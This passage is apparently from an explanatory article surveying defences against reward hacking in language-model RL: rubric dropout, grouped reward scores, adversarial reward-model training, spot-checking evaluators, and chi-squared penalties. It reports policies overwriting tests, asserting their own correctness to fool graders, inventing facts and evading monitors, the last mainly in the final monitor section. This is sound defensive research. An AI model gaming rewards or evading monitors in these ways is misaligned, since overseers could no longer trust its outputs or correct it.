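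Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the responses. Late in the undefended runs, the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. This makes it more likely that the decline was real, but doesn't show exactly how large it was.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout is meant to address a weakness of fixed rubrics. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across prompts, so a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one can collect the reward at every step. Rubric dropout omits a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, with a new selection at every step. It always keeps at least three criteria, and tests use the full rubric. The judge still grades all the criteria in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

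All the responses in a GRPO group share the same selection of criteria, or mask. Suppose that two identical responses satisfy the first of two criteria but not the second. If one were scored only on the first criterion and the other only on the second, they would earn rewards of 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other even though they are identical. A shared mask gives them the same reward.

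To see what the mask changes, let w be a criterion's weight and δ the difference between a response's verdict on that criterion and the group's average verdict. If training drops each criterion independently with probability f, the response's advantage before GRPO rescales it has:

average = (1 − f) × Σ wδ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The noisier signal for a response that depends on one criterion may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one.

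However, before rescaling, dropout doesn't change which responses have the higher average advantage. A trick that satisfies the "well-organized" criterion still raises the reward whenever that criterion is kept. If the judge overrates a response on every criterion, dropping some of them doesn't remove the error. Yang and colleagues present the variance argument as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

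Those results, for the 8-billion-parameter policy, were:

| Topic | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised late gold scores by up to 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science, with little change in the reward on training prompts. The gold score still declined after its peak, in science by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks differed much less than the late scores, so dropout mainly reduces the harm from stopping training too late, and a developer who stopped at the right step would gain little from it.

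The medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every setting had only one run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. Its late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run improved. The evidence from science is better because dropout raised scores by 2.1 to 7.0 points across all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

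Ordinary dropout works less well when criteria overlap. In a rubric about a childhood elbow injury, one criterion requires an explanation involving ligament laxity and another requires that exact phrase. If training drops each criterion independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so both would be absent half the time. At 8 billion parameters, this raised late gold scores above ordinary dropout by another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine. The repeated medical runs are again a reason for caution, since block dropout scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in one pair and 1.1 points lower in the other.

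Yang and colleagues also tried an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0%, lower than with no defence. They suspect that the extra weight falls on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### Treating close scores as ties

Reward models pose a different problem, because their continuous scores almost never tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines oversensitivity as the probability that a reward model's scores for two equally good responses differ by more than a chosen tolerance. One of the paper's prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, −18.8, slightly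 higher than Farah's score.

A reward model can be oversensitive even if it ranks every good response above every bad one. Suppose that good responses have a true quality of 1 and bad ones 0, and that the reward model's score adds an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But two points drawn at random from an interval of length 1 are more than ε apart with probability (1 − ε)², so the scores of two equally good responses differ by more than 0.1 points 81% of the time.

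The average difference between them is a third of a point, which exponential tilting with β = 0.1 turns into odds of 28 to 1.

In this example, replacing each score with 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise would solve the problem. Developers don't know where the real boundaries between quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores the reward model can't reliably tell apart:

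1. They run the reward model on each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time. This is also called dropout, but it applies to the network instead of the rubric.
2. The spread of the four scores gives a standard deviation for each response.
3. For each pair of responses, they calculate the probability that the true scores differ by less than a margin Δ, assuming normal distributions.
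4. They group the responses so that this probability exceeds a set minimum for every pair within a group.
5. Each response's reward is the rank of its group.

If two scores differ by m and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the probability in the third step is:

P = Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and the minimum probability to 80%. If two responses score 4 and 9, with standard deviations of 3 and 4, then s is 5 and P is 84%, so they can share a group and earn the same reward. If the second response scored 12 instead, P would be 66% and they would have to be in different groups.

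Ties matter especially in GRPO, which would otherwise magnify even tiny differences in score.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the user's instructions better. In the other 20%, the two responses were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and lost less of its ability to follow instructions.

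They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against four public reward models, with a weak and a strong KL penalty and three runs per setting. Across three benchmarks, grouping improved the average by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. The researchers count the other 14 as ties. The average scores on the MATH benchmark show what this count leaves out:

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, grouped | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, grouped |
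|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping scores produced its three largest gains where training on raw scores had done serious damage, and all three policies trained on grouped scores still scored below the untrained model's 47.2. Grouping therefore did more to limit damage than to improve the model's mathematics.

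The drop from 51.6 to 33.4 with Skywork V2 counts as a tie because the three runs had a standard deviation of 28 points. One of them had collapsed into answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The paper's finding that grouping is never significantly worse doesn't rule out an occasional failed run.

Grouping made training take about 15% longer. The researchers chose its margins using only 13 handwritten prompts, so it's unclear how well those margins suit other tasks. The method also removes only small differences in score, so an exploit that raises the score well beyond the margin still earns a higher rank. Switching off parts of one model won't reveal an error the model makes consistently.

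### Finding exploits before the policy does

To correct large errors, developers can search for them and add them to the reward model's training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this search in a method called Adv-RM. They trained a separate policy to find responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The attacking policy's reward is:

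target's score − λ × second model's score

The response receives this reward only if the target scores it above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, it receives a much lower one.

Suppose λ is 10 and both models' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 1.5 on the target gets 11.5 if it scores −1 on the second model, but −13.5 if it also scores 1.5 on the second model. The search therefore favours errors that the second model does not share.

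The researchers kept a response only if this difference was unusually large compared with ordinary responses. They paired each response they kept with an ordinary one that the target had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

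No human labels these pairs, so the method depends on the attacking responses really being worse. The researchers tested this by attacking three leading public reward models and asking human annotators to judge 50 pairs for each:

| Target | Attacks that humans confirmed | A response that scored highly |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
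| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Has no punctuation |

For the last target, automatic labelling could have mislabelled about one pair in five. The flaws also differed between models, so a list of exploits from one reward model may be of little use for another.

The search also made disagreement between reward models more informative. In a test with a gold reward model, the difference between the two models' scores had a correlation with true quality of −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacking policy's responses. This supports using disagreement to find bad examples, but not necessarily penalising it throughout training.

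Policies trained against the improved reward model kept beating their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Their peak quality was only slightly higher in the test with a gold reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which barely reflected the extra stability.

Two rounds of adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 of the new pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The main gap is that the method misses errors shared by both reward models. If both overrate an exploit, the attacking policy is strongly rewarded for avoiding it, so the exploit never enters the new training data. The reward model may therefore still have exploitable flaws even when the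 search finds nothing more.

### Giving the evaluator a few correct answers

A few known answers can expose errors that all the evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this on grade-school mathematics problems, where the language model Qwen3-4B-Base graded its own solutions. The reward was the log probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

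Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and included claims to be correct, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In further runs, accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator received the true answer for a random 10% of problems before giving its verdict, and declined only slightly when it received the answer for 1%. Averaging the verdicts of four different models had not prevented the collapse. The policy couldn't limit its exploits to unchecked problems, because the prompt for writing a solution didn't include the true answer or indicate whether the evaluator would receive it.

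One reason that 1% was enough may be the logarithm in the reward. Suppose that the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for a correct solution. For a wrong solution that insists it is correct, the probability is 99% without the true answer but 0.1% with it. The reward for insisting, compared with a correct solution, is then:

| Reward | Change on an unchecked problem | Change on a checked problem | Average change with 1% checked |
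|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | +0.041 | −6.86 | −0.028 |
| Probability itself | +0.040 | −0.95 | +0.030 |

With the logarithm, the rare checks are enough to remove the benefit of the exploit. If the reward used plain probabilities, developers would need to check about 4% of problems to do the same. Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but this training method did not, so the large penalty kept its full size. The study did not test this explanation, but the explanation suggests that checking 1% of problems may be too little for other rewards.

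The experiment used a single set of problems with short, definite answers. Medical advice and creative writing don't have such answers, so developers would have to pay experts to write reference answers or judge a sample of responses. Retraining a reward model on newly labelled responses also brings in outside information, but it corrects the evaluator only at the next update, whereas including the true answer in the evaluator's prompt can correct the verdict immediately.

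### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A penalty on the policy's behaviour can help even when nobody knows what the exploit looks like. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose an alternative to the usual KL penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as optimisation that lowers true reward below the base policy's level.

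This assumption leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy can then be split into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

The error also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with true reward under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average error, but by no more than √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average, under the new policy, of each behaviour's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1. This limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives:

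gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the proxy reward has risen by only 0.5, the lower limit is −0.125, so true reward may have fallen. Developers need to label only the base policy's behaviour to estimate r.

The chi-squared divergence also responds much more strongly than KL divergence to behaviour that was once extremely rare. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy that favoured the rarer errors has a far smaller KL divergence than the other policy, but both have a chi-squared divergence of about 100. (Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this example, because the errors have infinite variance.) However, like KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence penalises a rare good habit as heavily as an equally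 rare exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, so it can miss the effect of small changes that accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty counts those abnormal glucose levels directly.

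Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the base policy's behaviour from the new policy's and used its output to estimate the divergence. They tested the method in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and in a simple game where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

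| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level KL | Occupancy-based chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The occupancy penalty did best in all four. In the glucose simulation, it achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward (−43.4), while the action-level penalty achieved none.

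These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by measuring true reward. A developer would need some measurements of true reward to do the same, although the occupancy penalty worked reasonably well over a wider range of strengths. The network's estimate of the divergence can also be wrong.

For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, the occupancy and action-level penalties are identical, so only the change from KL to chi-squared divergence can help. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, the gold reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). Without a penalty, the gold reward fell to 9.16, so using either penalty mattered far more than which one was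 used. They expect occupancy to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but did not test such agents.

### Penalties from a monitor

Developers can also add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects exploitation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, mainly on coding problems where the policy could overwrite the tests. The monitors were either LLM judges or probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations.

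Simple penalties gave little protection, and most runs still ended in exploitation. The policy learned to produce exploits that the monitor missed. For example, it added explanations after the code in 5% of exploits without a monitor but in 29% when the LLM judge was monitoring, and these explanations made the judge slightly less accurate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also shows that this kind of training pressure can hide shortcuts instead of removing them (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

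The kind of mistakes a monitor made mattered more than its accuracy before training. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher initial accuracy, because random mistakes give the policy no pattern to learn.

Better designs helped Wong and colleagues limit exploitation. They used a more capable judge, made the monitors flag more responses and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. With probes, they discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them. In the coding experiments, discarding had stopped the policy from learning to shift its activations to evade the probe, though some runs still ended in exploitation.

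The researchers applied these changes to two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both kinds of monitor reduced this behaviour to the level of a policy trained without that incentive. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the policy could exploit the reward by inventing facts. The improved judge cut the rate of this exploitation by 86 percentage points compared with no monitor, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The researchers conclude that no intervention fully removed exploitation without affecting performance.
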